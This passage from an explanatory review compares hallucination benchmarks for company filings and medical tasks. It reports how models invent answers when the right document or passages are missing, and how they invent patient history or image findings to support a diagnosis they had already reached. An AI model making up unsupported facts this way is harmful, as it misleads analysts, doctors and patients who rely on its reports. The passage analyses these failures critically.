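Larger models in the Qwen3 family scored higher. The versions with 8, 14, 30 and 235 billion parameters scored 0.3%, 1.7%, 8.0% and 13.5% on cross-company questions, and 12.8%, 26.4%, 31.7% and 39.9% on single documents. All four are general open models from the same maker and generation, so neither financial training nor openness can account for the rise. Size therefore probably explains much of the gap between the closed and finance-tuned models.

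Size doesn't explain all of the differences in scores, though. DeepSeek-V3, with 685 billion parameters, got only 3.1% of the cross-company questions right, less than Fin-R1, and no open model reached half of GPT-4.1's score. OpenAI does not publish the size of its models, so outsiders can't tell how much of their lead is due to size.

The comparison with Qwen3 isn't fully matched either. FinanceConnect-13B dates from 2023 and the Qwen3 models from 2025, which puts the older model at a disadvantage. DianJin-R1's developers ran a cleaner test, comparing their model, which is also finance-tuned, with its own base model.

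### Wrong answers and missing answers

The accuracy figures lump wrong answers together with missing ones, but the judges' labels make it possible to separate the two:

| Models | Incorrect, single-document | Incorrect, cross-company | Failure, single-document | Failure, cross-company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed | 15.3% | 31.2% | 0.1% | 0.6% |
| General open | 23.1% | 38.2% | 1.7% | 24.5% |
| Finance-tuned open | 40.5% | 39.0% | 1.9% | 37.0% |

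The finance-tuned models gave slightly fewer incorrect answers across companies than on single documents, but their failures rose from 2% to 37%. Their gap to the closed models shrank from 25 points to 8 when measured by incorrect answers, although it doubled when measured by accuracy.

A third way to count leaves out the failures, because a model shouldn't get credit for returning nothing. Of the remaining answers, the finance-tuned models got 41% wrong on single documents and 62% across companies, compared with 15% and 31% for the closed models. The gap grows modestly, from 26 points to 31. This is probably the best of the three measures for hallucination, because it covers only replies that a reader might believe. But it misses any false statements in off-topic text, which counts as a failure.

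Some models may have failed because they lost part of the input, which averaged 43,700 words per question, a lot for a small model. But size alone does not explain the failures. DeepSeek-V3 failed on 61% of the cross-company questions, its successor V3.2 on 8%, and the much smaller Qwen3-30B on fewer than 1%. Models of any size differ in how they handle long inputs, and the way the testers ran each model may also have contributed.

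The labels also show that Fin-R1 had the top score because its answers were more complete. On single documents, only 25% of its answers were partial, compared with 46% of GPT-4.1's, but 17.8% were incorrect, slightly more than GPT-4.1's 15.2%. DeepSeek-V3's accuracy was only 18.1%, but just 16.5% of its answers were incorrect. The best open models therefore contradicted the reference on single documents about as rarely as the closed ones did.

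### Which errors the finance-tuned models make

The judges also named the type of error in every answer that was not fully correct. They counted invented figures, invented facts about a company, unsupported comparisons and unsupported trends as hallucinations. Jiang and colleagues found consistently higher hallucination rates in the finance-tuned models than in the other two groups. The most common hallucination was an invented fact about a single company, such as a policy or a lawsuit.

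On questions that needed several documents, the same models made fewer mistakes with units, rounding and calculation than the general open models. Financial training seems to have improved their handling of numbers but not their accuracy about what a filing contains.

This evidence has two weaknesses. Jiang and colleagues counted an error type whenever any one of the three judges named it, which raises the rates. They also compared hallucination rates between groups of models that differ in size as well as training, so it is unclear whether Fin-R1 hallucinates more than a general model with 7 billion parameters.

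Across all groups combined, cross-company questions produced 4,834 more unsupported comparisons than single-document questions, and 3,964 more cases in which a model confused companies or other names. On multi-year questions, 35% of the errors came from misunderstanding the question's purpose. When asked how something had changed, models often summarised each year without describing the change.

### When the model must find the passage

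In practice, software has to find the passages first. Jiang and colleagues repeated the test with four models on 500 questions of each kind, giving each model the five passages that a search returned. They tried five search set-ups. The table shows each model's accuracy with the right passages and its best result with any of the searches.

| Model | Single-document | Multi-year | Cross-company |
|---|---|---|---|
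| GPT-5 | 43.0% → 26.2% | 43.5% → 18.8% | 43.6% → 10.8% |
| Qwen3-235B | 39.9% → 23.8% | 19.7% → 5.6% | 13.5% → 3.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 18.1% → 8.2% | 8.2% → 1.6% | 3.1% → 1.0% |
| Fin-R1 | 57.5% → 10.8% | 9.7% → 3.0% | 3.3% → 1.2% |

No combination of model and search exceeded 27%. The true drop on the multi-year and cross-company questions is probably larger, because the retrieval test used only questions that needed five passages or fewer. Fin-R1 fell from first place on single documents to well behind GPT-5, so its strong result in the main experiment depended on being given the right passage.

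Most of the loss came from the search. On single-document questions, even the best set-up had the right passage in its first ten results only 45% of the time. On cross-company questions, the first ten results covered less than 10% of the material needed, and the search missed at least one company in 57.6% of cases.

Keyword search and search by meaning failed in different ways. Keyword search matches exact terms and works well when the question contains a year. It found evidence from the right year for 94.3% of the multi-year questions, against 74.7% for search by meaning. Search by meaning did better when companies used different words for the same thing, and returned evidence on several companies in 23.8% of cases, compared with 10.4% for keyword search. Combining the two gave worse results, because their top results hardly overlapped and the merged list included irrelevant results from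 both.

A model that receives the wrong passages should report that the evidence is missing. GPT-5 mostly did not, so poor retrieval led to false statements about companies. When it used its best search on single-document questions, none of its 500 answers was labelled a failure, the label that most refusals should have received. Of those answers, 40% were incorrect, compared with 15% when it was given the right passage. With the same change, Fin-R1's share of incorrect answers rose from 18% to 52%.

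### Restoring a missing number

In *FAITH*, Zhang, Fu and colleagues (2025) test how well models read tables and calculate from them. They took sentences from the management's discussion sections of 453 large US companies' annual reports, removed a number from each, and had models restore it using the report's tables and the neighbouring sentences. The original number serves as the reference answer, so nobody has to write one. The scoring accepts the same number in different formats, such as "$1,230 million" and "USD 1.23 billion".

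Many numbers in such a text cannot be recovered from the tables. In a trial with nine companies, experts judged only 300 of 1,124 to be recoverable. For the main set, Zhang and colleagues kept a number only if GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro all classified it as recoverable, which left 2,406. This rule had proved reliable in the trial, where the experts agreed in 276 of 287 such cases. But it removes the numbers on which the three models disagreed, which are likely to be the hardest, and it may favour those models, which took the first three places.

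| Model | Access | Numbers restored correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Closed | 95.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Closed | 91.9% |
| GPT-4.1 | Closed | 89.2% |
| Qwen3-32B | Open | 73.9% |
| GPT-4.1 nano | Closed | 70.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | Closed | 50.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Open | 47.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Open | 37.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | Open | 30.6% |

The two light versions of closed models did no better than Qwen3-32B, an open model. Here too, the difference between open and closed models has less to do with access than it first appears.

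Zhang and colleagues stress that errors increase with the complexity of the calculation. On numbers that depend on three or more values, five of the eight open models scored 0%, two scored 10% and one scored 40%, while Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 90%. But the trial set has only eight such numbers and the main set only ten, so a single answer in the main set changes a model's score by ten percentage points.

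Comparisons of one item across years or categories provide better evidence. The trial set, which experts sorted by hand, has 58 of them. Llama 3.1 8B restored 35% of the numbers that only had to be looked up and 7% of those that needed a comparison. Qwen3-32B dropped from 81% to 34%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro only from 97% to 91%. Results on the larger main set do not confirm the pattern. Llama scored 48% on looking up and 50% on comparisons, and Qwen3-8B did twice as well on calculations with two different items as on looking up. The models themselves sorted the cases in that set, so some may be in the wrong category.

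Even when no calculation is needed, models often find the right figure but lose its scale, writing "$150" for $150 million. Correcting this error alone would raise Llama 3.3 70B's score from 37.0% to 57.7%. The error also helps explain why that model scored below the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B in the main set, although it scored twice as high in the trial. An error by a factor of a million may be less dangerous to readers than a subtler one, because it is easy to spot.

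A property deal in one of the reports shows a harder failure. A fund bought a 90% interest in a venture for a price that the test had blanked out. The venture then bought a shopping centre, Mohawk Commons, for $62.1 million. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 took 90% of the purchase price and answered $55.9 million. But the venture had borrowed much of the money. A table gave the reporting company's share of the mortgage as $7.2 million and its ownership as 18.1%, from which Gemini 2.5 Pro worked out the answer:

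- total mortgage = 7.2 / 0.181 ≈ $39.7 million
- money put in by the owners = 62.1 − 39.7 = $22.4 million
- the fund's 90% share = 0.9 × 22.4 ≈ $20.2 million

This matches the report, though Gemini's rounding happened to help slightly. Without intermediate rounding, the same calculation gives $20.1 million. The other two models made no arithmetic mistakes and used only figures from the text, but they skipped the table, so their answer was almost three times too high.

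### When the filing does not contain the answer

People sometimes ask about something the document doesn't cover, or upload the wrong file. Every question in *FAITH* has an answer, so abstaining never improves a model's score. In *Expect the Unexpected*, Kamble, Russak and colleagues (2025) test whether models answer when the document has the answer and abstain when it doesn't, using FailSafeQA, their set of 220 questions on annual reports. They work for Writer, which sells language models, including one for finance.

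Each question comes in several versions. In some the model should still answer: the question has spelling mistakes, is incomplete or avoids technical terms, or the report contains the garbled characters typical of a scan. In two others the model should decline, because the report is missing or belongs to a different question. Kamble and colleagues report two scores for each of 24 models:

- robustness (R) = the share of questions that the model answers acceptably in every version that has an answer
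- context grounding (G) = the share of cases without the right document in which the model declines

They combine the two as 1.25 × R × G / (0.25 × G + R), an average that gives more weight to declining.

| Model | Robustness | Context grounding | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Palmyra-Fin (finance, from Writer) | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.81 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.71 |
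| OpenAI o3-mini | 0.90 | 0.59 | 0.63 |
| GPT-4o | 0.85 | 0.47 | 0.52 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.80 | 0.37 | 0.41 |

o3-mini, the model that handled badly worded questions best, still made up an answer in 41% of the cases where the right document was missing. DeepSeek-R1 did so in 63%. Both models reason at length before answering, but this evidently didn't help them detect that the document was missing. Requests for a piece of writing, such as a blog post, were riskier than plain questions. Among the prompts it should have declined, o3-mini declined only 27% of the writing requests, compared with 63% of the questions.

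These results don't follow the usual ranking. Palmyra-Fin, a finance-tuned model, came first, and a general open model with 7 billion parameters declined to answer without evidence more reliably than GPT-4o. However, Palmyra-Fin beat Qwen2.5-32B in context grounding by only about four of 440 cases, and Palmyra-Fin's maker designed the test. The judge was another Qwen2.5 model, which might have biased the scores towards Qwen2.5 models. The safer conclusion is that declining when evidence is missing is a separate skill that depends on how a maker trained the model, and only loosely on the model's size or whether it is open.

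Newer models have become much better at recognising when a document lacks the requested information. *HALC-Bench* (Dilmegani) uses 204 questions about metrics that the document does not contain. By August 2026, GPT-5.5 avoided inventing evidence 98.1% of the time, Gemini 3.1 Pro 96.6% and Claude Opus 4.8 81.4%. The test isn't specific to finance, and noticing that a metric is absent is easier than noticing that one of five passages comes from the wrong year.

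### Catching the errors afterwards

Because models make mistakes, firms can add a detector, a second model that checks each answer against the filing before anyone sees it. *PHANTOM* (Ji, Seyler and colleagues, 2025) introduced a test for such detectors. Each example starts with a short passage from a filing, a question, and an answer that people had confirmed was either correct or hallucinated. The team then lengthened the input by adding text around the passage, and varied where the evidence appeared. Models without special training had severe difficulty detecting hallucinations in long inputs, but fine-tuning open models on the data looked promising.

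A follow-up study, *Beyond Binary Detection* (Chen, Zhu and Wang, 2026), reports that Llama 3.3 70B wrote both the correct and the hallucinated answers in the test, and that the inputs run to as many as 30,000 tokens. The study also found a flaw in the 15,443 pairs of answers it examined, which is that the hallucinated answers averaged 76.5 words and the correct ones 35.0. No hallucinated answer had fewer than 28 words, while more than half of the correct ones did. A program that labelled answers under 28 words correct and the rest hallucinated would be right at least 75% of the time without reading the filing. A good score on this test may therefore partly reflect sensitivity to length.

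Chen and colleagues then generated new hallucinations in nine categories and ran a detector on them. It missed 5% of the invented regulatory claims and 7% of the false numbers, but 38% of the reasoning errors and 47% of the hallucinations in PHANTOM's own style. It was better at catching small alterations than answers that departed further from the truth. Unlike in the original test, longer inputs did not make it miss more, probably because this detector received the correct answer along with the filing. It could compare the two answers, with little need to search the filing.

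The detector's overall accuracy was 80.2%. A new version, which first classifies answers as hallucinated or not and then identifies the type of hallucination, reached 95.6%. Because 3,654 of the 4,085 answers were hallucinated, flagging all of them would have scored 89.4%, higher than the first version but lower than the second. The detector's main aid is the correct answer, which no one has in real use.

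The proportions are also reversed in real use. Most answers are sound, so false alarms matter much more. If 50 of 1,000 answers contain a hallucination, a detector that catches 48 of them and wrongly flags 10% of the sound ones will flag 143 answers. An analyst would have to check all 143 against the filing and would find that 95 were sound.

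## How models go wrong on medical questions and patient records

In most of the tests on company filings, the model had the relevant text in its input. Medical use is more varied. A patient may ask a question without supplying any text, so the model has to rely on what it learned in training. A student may supply a textbook passage and ask about it. A doctor may use software that records a consultation and passes the transcript to a model, which writes the note for the patient's file.

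Published hallucination rates for medical tasks range from about 1.5% to more than 70%, partly because the tasks differ and partly because some researchers count sentences while others count whole answers. The studies mostly used models from 2023 to early 2025, which newer models have since replaced, so their results are now more useful for showing how errors arise than for predicting how often they will occur.

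### Answering from memory

Pal, Umapathi and Sankarasubbu (2023), in *Med-HALT*, built one of the first tests of medical hallucination. It has three kinds of question, the first two adapted from medical exams in India, Spain, Taiwan and the United States:

- False confidence: the model receives an exam question with a randomly chosen answer that the prompt presents as correct. It has to judge whether that answer is right and explain why.
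- None of the above: the researchers replaced the right option with "None of the above", so the model has to reject every other option.
- Fake questions: the model has to recognise that a question makes no sense. Experts wrote some of the 1,858 fake questions and GPT-3.5 wrote the rest.

A right answer earns one point and a wrong one loses a quarter of a point, as in many medical exams. This penalty is too small to discourage guessing, because a random guess among four options gains 0.25 × 1 − 0.75 × 0.25 ≈ 0.06 points on average. The formula has no separate score for abstaining.

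The table shows the percentage of questions that some of the models got right. The "Chat" models are the same Llama models after further general training to follow instructions.

| Model | Access | False confidence | None of the above | Fake questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | Open | 42.21% | 77.53% | 97.26% |
| Llama 2 70B Chat | Open | 13.34% | 14.96% | 5.49% |
| Llama 2 13B | Open | 1.72% | 74.38% | 89.45% |
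| Llama 2 13B Chat | Open | 7.95% | 33.43% | 21.48% |
| GPT-3.5 | Closed | 34.15% | 27.64% | 71.64% |
| text-davinci-003 | Closed | 16.76% | 63.89% | 82.72% |

Every model got fewer than half of the false-confidence questions right. Llama 2 70B, an open model, beat both closed ones on all three tests, the reverse of the usual ranking. The Chat version did far worse than the original, and Pal and colleagues conclude that instruction training can make a model more prone to hallucination. Training a model to be helpful may well teach it to answer any question, including nonsensical ones. Formatting could explain part of the drop on false confidence, where the scoring program couldn't parse 41% of the Chat version's replies. But the program parsed all the replies to the fake questions, and the drop there was even larger.

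However, a model could score 100% on two of the tests by rejecting everything, because "None of the above" is always the right choice in one and every question in the other is fake. Falcon 40B, another open model, got 99.89% of the fake questions right but only 18.66% of the false-confidence questions. Its near-perfect score may come more from a tendency to reject questions than from an ability to tell real ones from fake ones.

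*Med-HALT* also tests for invented references. The model receives the title, abstract, link or identification number of an article in PubMed, the main index of medical research, and must give the matching link or title. A model that can't identify the article can easily produce a convincing false title.

Falcon 40B scored exactly 40.46% on three of the four reference tests, and three other models scored exactly 40.46% on at least one. Different models are very unlikely to have reproduced exactly the same share of 4,916 articles, so they probably gave a stock reply that happened to count as correct for that share. When Falcon 40B received an article's link, which contains the identification number, it gave the right title only 0.06% of the time. GPT-3.5 gave the right title from the number in 0.29% of cases, which is probably closer to what these models could reproduce.

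*CLINIC* (2025) uses the same three kinds of question as *Med-HALT* to test medical models in several languages. It makes the false-confidence questions harder by offering only wrong options. Kim and colleagues used *Med-HALT* to compare 11 models.

### Recognising a false answer

Whether a model can recognise someone else's false answer is a separate matter. Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *MedHallu*, test this with 10,000 questions from PubMedQA, a collection based on research articles. Each question comes with a correct answer, and the team had Qwen2.5-14B, an open general model, write a false one to go with it:

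1. Qwen receives the question, the correct answer and the source text, and writes an answer that resembles the correct one but is wrong. Its length has to be within 10% of the correct answer's. This avoids the flaw in the PHANTOM test on filings, where hallucinated answers were about twice as long as correct ones.
2. Three models see both answers without the source and choose the more accurate one. The false answer stays in the set if it fools at least one of them. It counts as easy if it fools one, medium if it fools two and hard if it fools all three.
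3. Another program checks that the two answers don't mean the same thing.
4. If the answer fails a check, GPT-4o mini comments on it and Qwen tries again. After several failures, the team keeps the attempt most similar to the correct answer and labels it easy.

One example of a false answer is that aspirin reduces inflammation by blocking calcium channels in immune cells, when it actually blocks an enzyme. But 76% of the set belongs to a category called "misinterpretation of question", and the paper's example there is less clearly false. The question is whether high-dose vitamin C improves survival in sepsis, and the answer is that vitamin C is water-soluble and supports the immune system, which is true but irrelevant. If many of the actual answers resemble this example, the test partly measures whether a model can recognise an irrelevant answer. Incomplete answers were the hardest to detect.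 In one test, the detector Qwen2.5-7B caught 54% of them, compared with 77% of the answers with invented evidence.

The main score is F1, which combines precision (the share of flagged answers that really are hallucinated) with recall (the share of hallucinated answers that the model flags):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Each model judged the answers once from memory and once with the source text.

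| Model | Type | F1 from memory | F1 with the source |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | General, closed | 0.737 | 0.877 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | General, open | 0.619 | 0.852 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | General, open | 0.553 | 0.839 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | General, open | 0.522 | 0.797 |
| UltraMedical 8B | Medical, open | 0.619 | 0.773 |
| Med42 8B | Medical, open | 0.416 | 0.797 |
| BioMistral 7B | Medical, open | 0.570 | 0.648 |
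| OpenBioLLM 8B | Medical, open | 0.484 | 0.424 |

When they relied on memory, most models were no better at detecting hallucinations than a program that flags every answer. Such a program would get an F1 score of 0.667 if half of the answers are hallucinated, as the precision figures suggest, and only GPT-4o scored higher.

The source text helped general models more than medical ones. Excluding GPT-4o, the nine general models averaged 0.554 from memory and 0.789 with the source text. (The paper gives 0.533 and 0.784, which don't match its own table.) The four medical models rose only from 0.522 to 0.660. Pandit and colleagues suggest that medical models gain less because they already have the knowledge, but that doesn't fit the results well, because the medical models did no better from memory than the general ones.

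The medical models also varied widely around their average. OpenBioLLM did worse when given the source, which suggests it had trouble following the task or using a longer input. The fairest comparison is between UltraMedical and Llama 3.1 8B, the general model it was built from. UltraMedical was better by 0.10 when answering from memory but worse by 0.02 with the source. Medical training may therefore have helped when the model had to rely on memory and made little difference when it could read the answer. Med42, built from the slightly older Llama 3, also matched Llama 3.1 when given the source.

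These scores don't show which models hallucinate least in their own answers, because every model judged the same ready-made ones.

### What a "not sure" option changes

The same team then let the models reply "not sure" instead of giving a verdict.

| Model | Type | F1 when forced to decide | F1 with "not sure" | Share of answers given a verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | General | 0.737 | 0.795 | 33.9% |
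| Qwen2.5-14B | General | 0.619 | 0.762 | 27.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | General | 0.522 | 0.517 | 98.2% |
| UltraMedical 8B | Medical | 0.619 | 0.585 | 69.7% |
| BioMistral 7B | Medical | 0.570 | 0.565 | 99.2% |
| OpenBioLLM 8B | Medical | 0.484 | 0.488 | 99.7% |

The stronger general models improved their scores, but they gave far fewer verdicts. GPT-4o decided only about a third of the cases, so a hospital using it this way would still need people to check the other two thirds. That may be better than confident mistakes, but the higher score doesn't mean GPT-4o became better at detection.

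Pandit and colleagues report that the medical models rarely chose "not sure", which is true of BioMistral and OpenBioLLM but not of UltraMedical. UltraMedical used the option for 30% of the answers and its general counterpart, Llama 3.1 8B, for only 2%, so medical training doesn't necessarily make a model less likely to abstain. UltraMedical's score still fell, which suggests that it didn't abstain on the cases it would have got wrong.

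### Working from a textbook passage

In *Quantifying Hallucinations in Language Language Models on Medical Textbooks*, Colelough, Bartels and Demner-Fushman (2026) measured how often a model hallucinates when the relevant passage is in its input. They gave Llama-70B-Instruct, an open general model, paragraphs from medical textbooks and had it write a question and an answer from each. Medically trained annotators compared the 5,543 pairs with the paragraphs and found hallucinations in 1,090 (19.7%).

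That rate is high for a model that only had to stick to a paragraph, but the model also had to write the questions, and the researchers counted irrelevant answers and failures to follow instructions as hallucinations. The annotators raised about 43 objections per 100 list questions and 32 per 100 multiple-choice questions, but only 12 per 100 questions in the other formats. A list that leaves out one item, or a multiple-choice question with two defensible options, is a bad exam question but doesn't necessarily contain a false statement. The rate for plain questions and answers is therefore probably nearer 12% than 20%.

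Colelough and colleagues also report that 98.8% of the pairs received the highest rating for "plausibility", but annotators were rating how relevant each pair was to general medical practice, not how convincing the answer was. A false answer about a common drug could therefore get the top rating. Only 67 pairs were rated lower, so at least 1,023 of the 1,090 hallucinated pairs received the top rating, which shows that relevance was no sign that an answer was true.

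In a second experiment, models of various sizes answered questions from the verified set. The hallucination rate fell from 27.1% for a model with 1 billion parameters to 9.3% for one with 70 billion. The paper names only six of the eight models in this experiment, and none of the six is as small as 1 billion parameters, so the source of the 27.1% figure is unclear. Negatively worded questions, such as which tuberculosis drug is *not* safe for a patient with HIV, produced 6 to 9% more hallucinations across the set than positively worded ones. Models also made errors when asked for complete lists. For example, when asked for all the conditions that rule out metformin, a diabetes drug, six of the eight models left some out or added false ones.

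### Writing up a consultation

Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025), in *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, report a much lower rate. They had a June 2023 version of GPT-4 write notes from transcripts of mock consultations with family doctors. They tried 18 set-ups with 25 transcripts each, producing 450 notes. Two doctors compared each note with its transcript, sentence by sentence, and a senior clinician settled disagreements.

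The doctors found hallucinations in 191 of 12,999 sentences, or 1.47%. They classed 84 of these (44%) as major, meaning the error could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment if nobody corrected it. They also found that the notes left out relevant information from 1,712 of the 49,590 sentences in the transcripts, or 3.45%, and classed 286 of these omissions (17%) as major.

The 1.47% for notes and the 19.7% for textbook passages aren't directly comparable, because the first is a share of sentences and the second is a share of question-answer pairs. A note had 29 sentences on average, so 100 notes contained about 42 hallucinations, 19 of them major. Counted per document, the notes were no better than the textbook pairs. The omission and hallucination rates for the notes aren't directly comparable either, because the omission rate is a share of sentences in the transcript and the hallucination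 rate is a share of sentences in the note.

The notes contained over three times as many major omissions as major hallucinations (64 per 100 notes compared with 19). Omissions were much more common overall, although Asgari and colleagues stress that a hallucination was more likely to be major. A doctor who checks only whether each sentence in a note is true will therefore miss most of the major errors.

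The hallucinations fell into four types:

- Fabrications (43%) add something that nobody said.
- Negations (30%) contradict a relevant fact, for example by recording that a patient has no allergy when the patient mentioned one.
- Contextual errors (17%) mix up unrelated topics.
- Causal errors (10%) give a cause for a condition that the doctor didn't give.

Major hallucinations were most common in the plan, the part of the note that sets out next steps for colleagues and patients. The researchers worried most about negations there. A later reader who finds one statement in the plan and its opposite elsewhere in the file can't tell which is right without the recording.

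#### How much the instructions matter

The results varied widely although the model stayed the same. When the instructions described every decision as "life or death", GPT-4's 25 notes contained 4 major hallucinations and 24 major omissions. A later version dropped that warning, used a stricter template, and instructed GPT-4 to write "unknown" where the transcript lacked information and to include all important negative findings. The notes then contained 1 major hallucination and 10 major omissions. The fall in hallucinations could be due to chance, but the fall in omissions is more convincing.

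When GPT-4 first extracted a list of facts from the transcript and then wrote the note, major hallucinations rose to 25 and major omissions to 47. This set-up produced 54 of the study's 191 hallucinations. A possible cause is that a fact such as "chest pain" can lose its meaning when the list separates it from the question that prompted it, but the study doesn't establish this.

The overall rate of 1.47% therefore combines good and bad set-ups and doesn't describe a product that anyone would use. It apparently also includes notes that clinicians wrote for comparison, which had slightly more hallucinations than the model's notes but fewer omissions. The researchers all worked for Tortus AI, which makes software for writing such notes, and they tuned the instructions on the same small collection of consultations. Real consultations, with interruptions and several problems at once, may be harder.

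#### Other patient records

Rates from other summarising tasks differ even more. *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a reporting checklist for summarising studies, cites published hallucination rates from 1.47% to 61.6%. *Comparing performance of seven fine-tuned open-source large language models* gives rates of 23 to 25% for open models that summarised reports of stroke procedures, in which doctors remove a clot from a blood vessel in the brain. The models named the wrong side of the body for the vessel in 45% of the hallucinations and the wrong vessel in 31%. The reports constantly repeat the names of sides and vessels, so a model has many chances to combine them wrongly.

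People make mistakes in summaries too. *Clinical Text Summarization* (2023) reports that models adapted to the task hallucinated less often than human experts. A hospital therefore needs to compare a model's notes with the ones its doctors write, not with perfect notes.

### Invented details in difficult cases

When a model suggests a diagnosis, it can invent details of the patient's history to support it. In *Multiple large language models versus experienced physicians in diagnosing challenging cases*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2025) tested seven closed models on 67 difficult cases with stomach or bowel symptoms. They chose cases from printed Chinese casebooks that were not available online, so that the models were unlikely to have seen them in training. Each model diagnosed each case four times, giving 1,876 responses. Physicians compared every response with the patient's record and counted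 any symptom, test result or medication missing from the record.

Invented details appeared in 685 responses, or 37%. The share ranged from 21.3% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 62.7% for Gemini 1.5 Pro. All seven models were general and closed, so neither specialisation nor openness can explain the 41-point gap. The result of comparing a medical model with "a closed model" could therefore depend heavily on which closed model the researchers chose.

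Diagnostic skill doesn't fully explain the gap either. Gemini 1.5 Pro's first-choice diagnosis was right 24.6% of the time, against 6.0% for GPT-3.5, yet Gemini invented details more often. Across all rounds of testing, models that hallucinated more tended to be less accurate. Within a single model, however, responses with an invented detail were hardly more likely to contain a wrong diagnosis. Yang and colleagues observed that the models often added such details to justify a diagnosis they had already reached.

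An invented detail can do harm even when the diagnosis is right. If a model's response mentions a normal scan that never took place, a doctor may decide not to order one.

The stronger models' wrong diagnoses seldom came from a lack of knowledge. The researchers attributed 55% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's errors to misinterpreting an important clue, 39% to ignoring one, and none to a gap in knowledge. Five gastroenterologists who reviewed their own mistakes attributed 64% of them to gaps in knowledge. Models answering questions about company filings made similar errors, misusing information that was already in the input.

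#### Findings that are not in the image

Models make up findings even more readily when they interpret medical images. In *Visual Large Language Models in Radiology*, von der Stück, Vuskov and colleagues (2026) showed seven models 180 images, 60 each of X-rays, CT scans and MRI scans. Radiologists had chosen one image per patient that clearly showed the problem. Each model read every image twice, once alone and once with the patient's age, sex and main complaint.

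In 74.4% of the 2,520 readings, the model described a finding that wasn't in the image. Gemini 2.0 had the lowest rate, 51.7%, and Perplexity AI the highest, 82.8%. The models got 17.3% of the diagnoses right. The false findings and wrong diagnoses are probably connected, because a model that names the wrong disease tends to describe the signs of that disease.

Giving the models information about the patient raised the share of correct diagnoses from 10.6% to 24.0% and reduced the share of readings with invented findings from 81.4% to 67.4%. These gains don't show that the models interpreted the images better, because their explanations often relied on the symptoms and hardly mentioned the image. A model given "sudden chest pain in a tall young man" can guess a collapsed lung without using the X-ray.

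Invented findings are hard for a layperson to spot. The researchers judged that the findings Gemini 2.0 described would fit its diagnosis in 95.6% of cases, whether or not they were in the image. Models mistook the type of scan or the part of the body, an error a doctor would notice immediately, in only 4.6% of all readings.

### Results for newer models

The most recent broad audit, published by Pan and colleagues in July 2026, found average hallucination rates above 74% across 15 models, including OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek-R1. An automated detector judged the responses using the team's broad definition of hallucination. The team also designed the audit as a stress test, so the figure doesn't estimate how often a patient would receive a false answer.

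In another part of the audit, a program took exam questions that each model had answered correctly and altered them over up to five rounds, for example by adding distracting stories or physiologically impossible values. The median model switched to a wrong answer on 94% of the questions, and even the most robust model, o4-mini, did so on 69%. High exam scores are therefore weak evidence of how a model copes with misleading questions, which *Med-HALT* also tried to create with its false suggestions.

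*A Multiagent Large Language Model Framework for Emergency Treatment Recommendation*, also from July 2026, tested six models on treatment advice for stroke patients. The average hallucination rate was 33.6% when a model worked alone and 20.6% when several model instances divided the work. Omissions also fell, from 38.5% to 24.5%. Extra steps don't always help, though, since extracting facts first had harmed the consultation notes.

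The strongest models of late 2026 are newer than those in the audit. Their large gains on AA-Omniscience suggest that they also make fewer false claims when answering medical questions from memory. Those gains are weaker evidence of improvement on consultation notes or scans, where the model has to report what its input contains and recall matters less.

### How researchers grade severity

Severity grading separates dangerous errors from trivial ones. In its simplest form, it divides errors into major and minor, as Asgari and colleagues did in their study of consultation notes. They then graded the major errors further by combining the harm an error could cause with how likely it is, a method borrowed from the safety assessment of medical devices.

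The level of harm depends on the injury and on how many patients it affects. In simplified form:

| Level | One patient | Several patients |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Minor injury, quick recovery | |
| Significant | Minor injury, slow recovery | Minor injury, quick recovery |
| Considerable | Severe injury, quick recovery | Minor injury, slow recovery |
| Major | Death or permanent incapacity | Severe injury, quick recovery |
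| Catastrophic | | Death or permanent incapacity |

The number of patients affected matters especially for software, because a flaw in a model's instructions can make it leave allergies out of every note it writes that week, while a tired doctor may leave one out of a single note.

The researchers rated likelihood in five bands: very low (under 1%), low (up to 10%), medium (10 to 60%), high (60 to 90%) and very high (over 90%). The rating depends on whether hallucinations are counted per sentence or per note. Major hallucinations made up 0.65% of sentences, which would be "very low", but there were 19 for every 100 notes, which would be "medium" if each was in a different note. The note is the more sensible unit because a single wrong sentence can harm a patient, and the researchers' own bands refer to a batch of 25 notes.

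Even a low rate of hallucination can be unsafe when hospitals produce many notes. Suppose a group of hospitals produces 1,000 notes a day. At the study's average rate, those notes would contain about 187 major hallucinations. If doctors caught nine out of ten, about 19 a day would still reach patients' files. The set-up that produced 1 major hallucination in 25 notes would produce 40 a day, and 4 would reach the files.

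Rare errors are also harder to catch. In this study, a doctor would read about 155 sentences for every major hallucination. After weeks of correct notes, many doctors would probably start skimming, so the share of errors they catch could fall as the model improves. If a model made half as many errors but doctors missed twice the share of them, it would be no safer.

A high error rate may do little harm if the errors are trivial or obvious. *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries* reports hallucinations and omissions in GPT-3.5's and GPT-4's summaries of 100 emergency visits, but individual errors had a low potential for harm on average. The average can still be low when a few errors are dangerous, for example if 99 are harmless and one deletes a penicillin allergy.

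Few studies grade the severity of errors. *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM* cites a review of 30 studies on medical summaries, only one of which analysed the risk to patients. Comparisons with doctors have the same gap. Asgari and colleagues compare their best set-ups with an earlier estimate that the average human-written note contains one error and four omissions. Their best set-ups made fewer errors per note, but the earlier study didn't assess how dangerous the human errors were, so the comparison doesn't show that the set-ups' errors were less harmful.

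## What training on medical or financial text does to a model

Developers train models further on medical or financial text to make them more reliable in those fields. But in the revised version of their study, Kim and colleagues found that medical models hallucinated more than general ones. The median share of responses free of hallucination was 76.6% across the seven general models and 51.3% across the four medical ones (p = 0.012).

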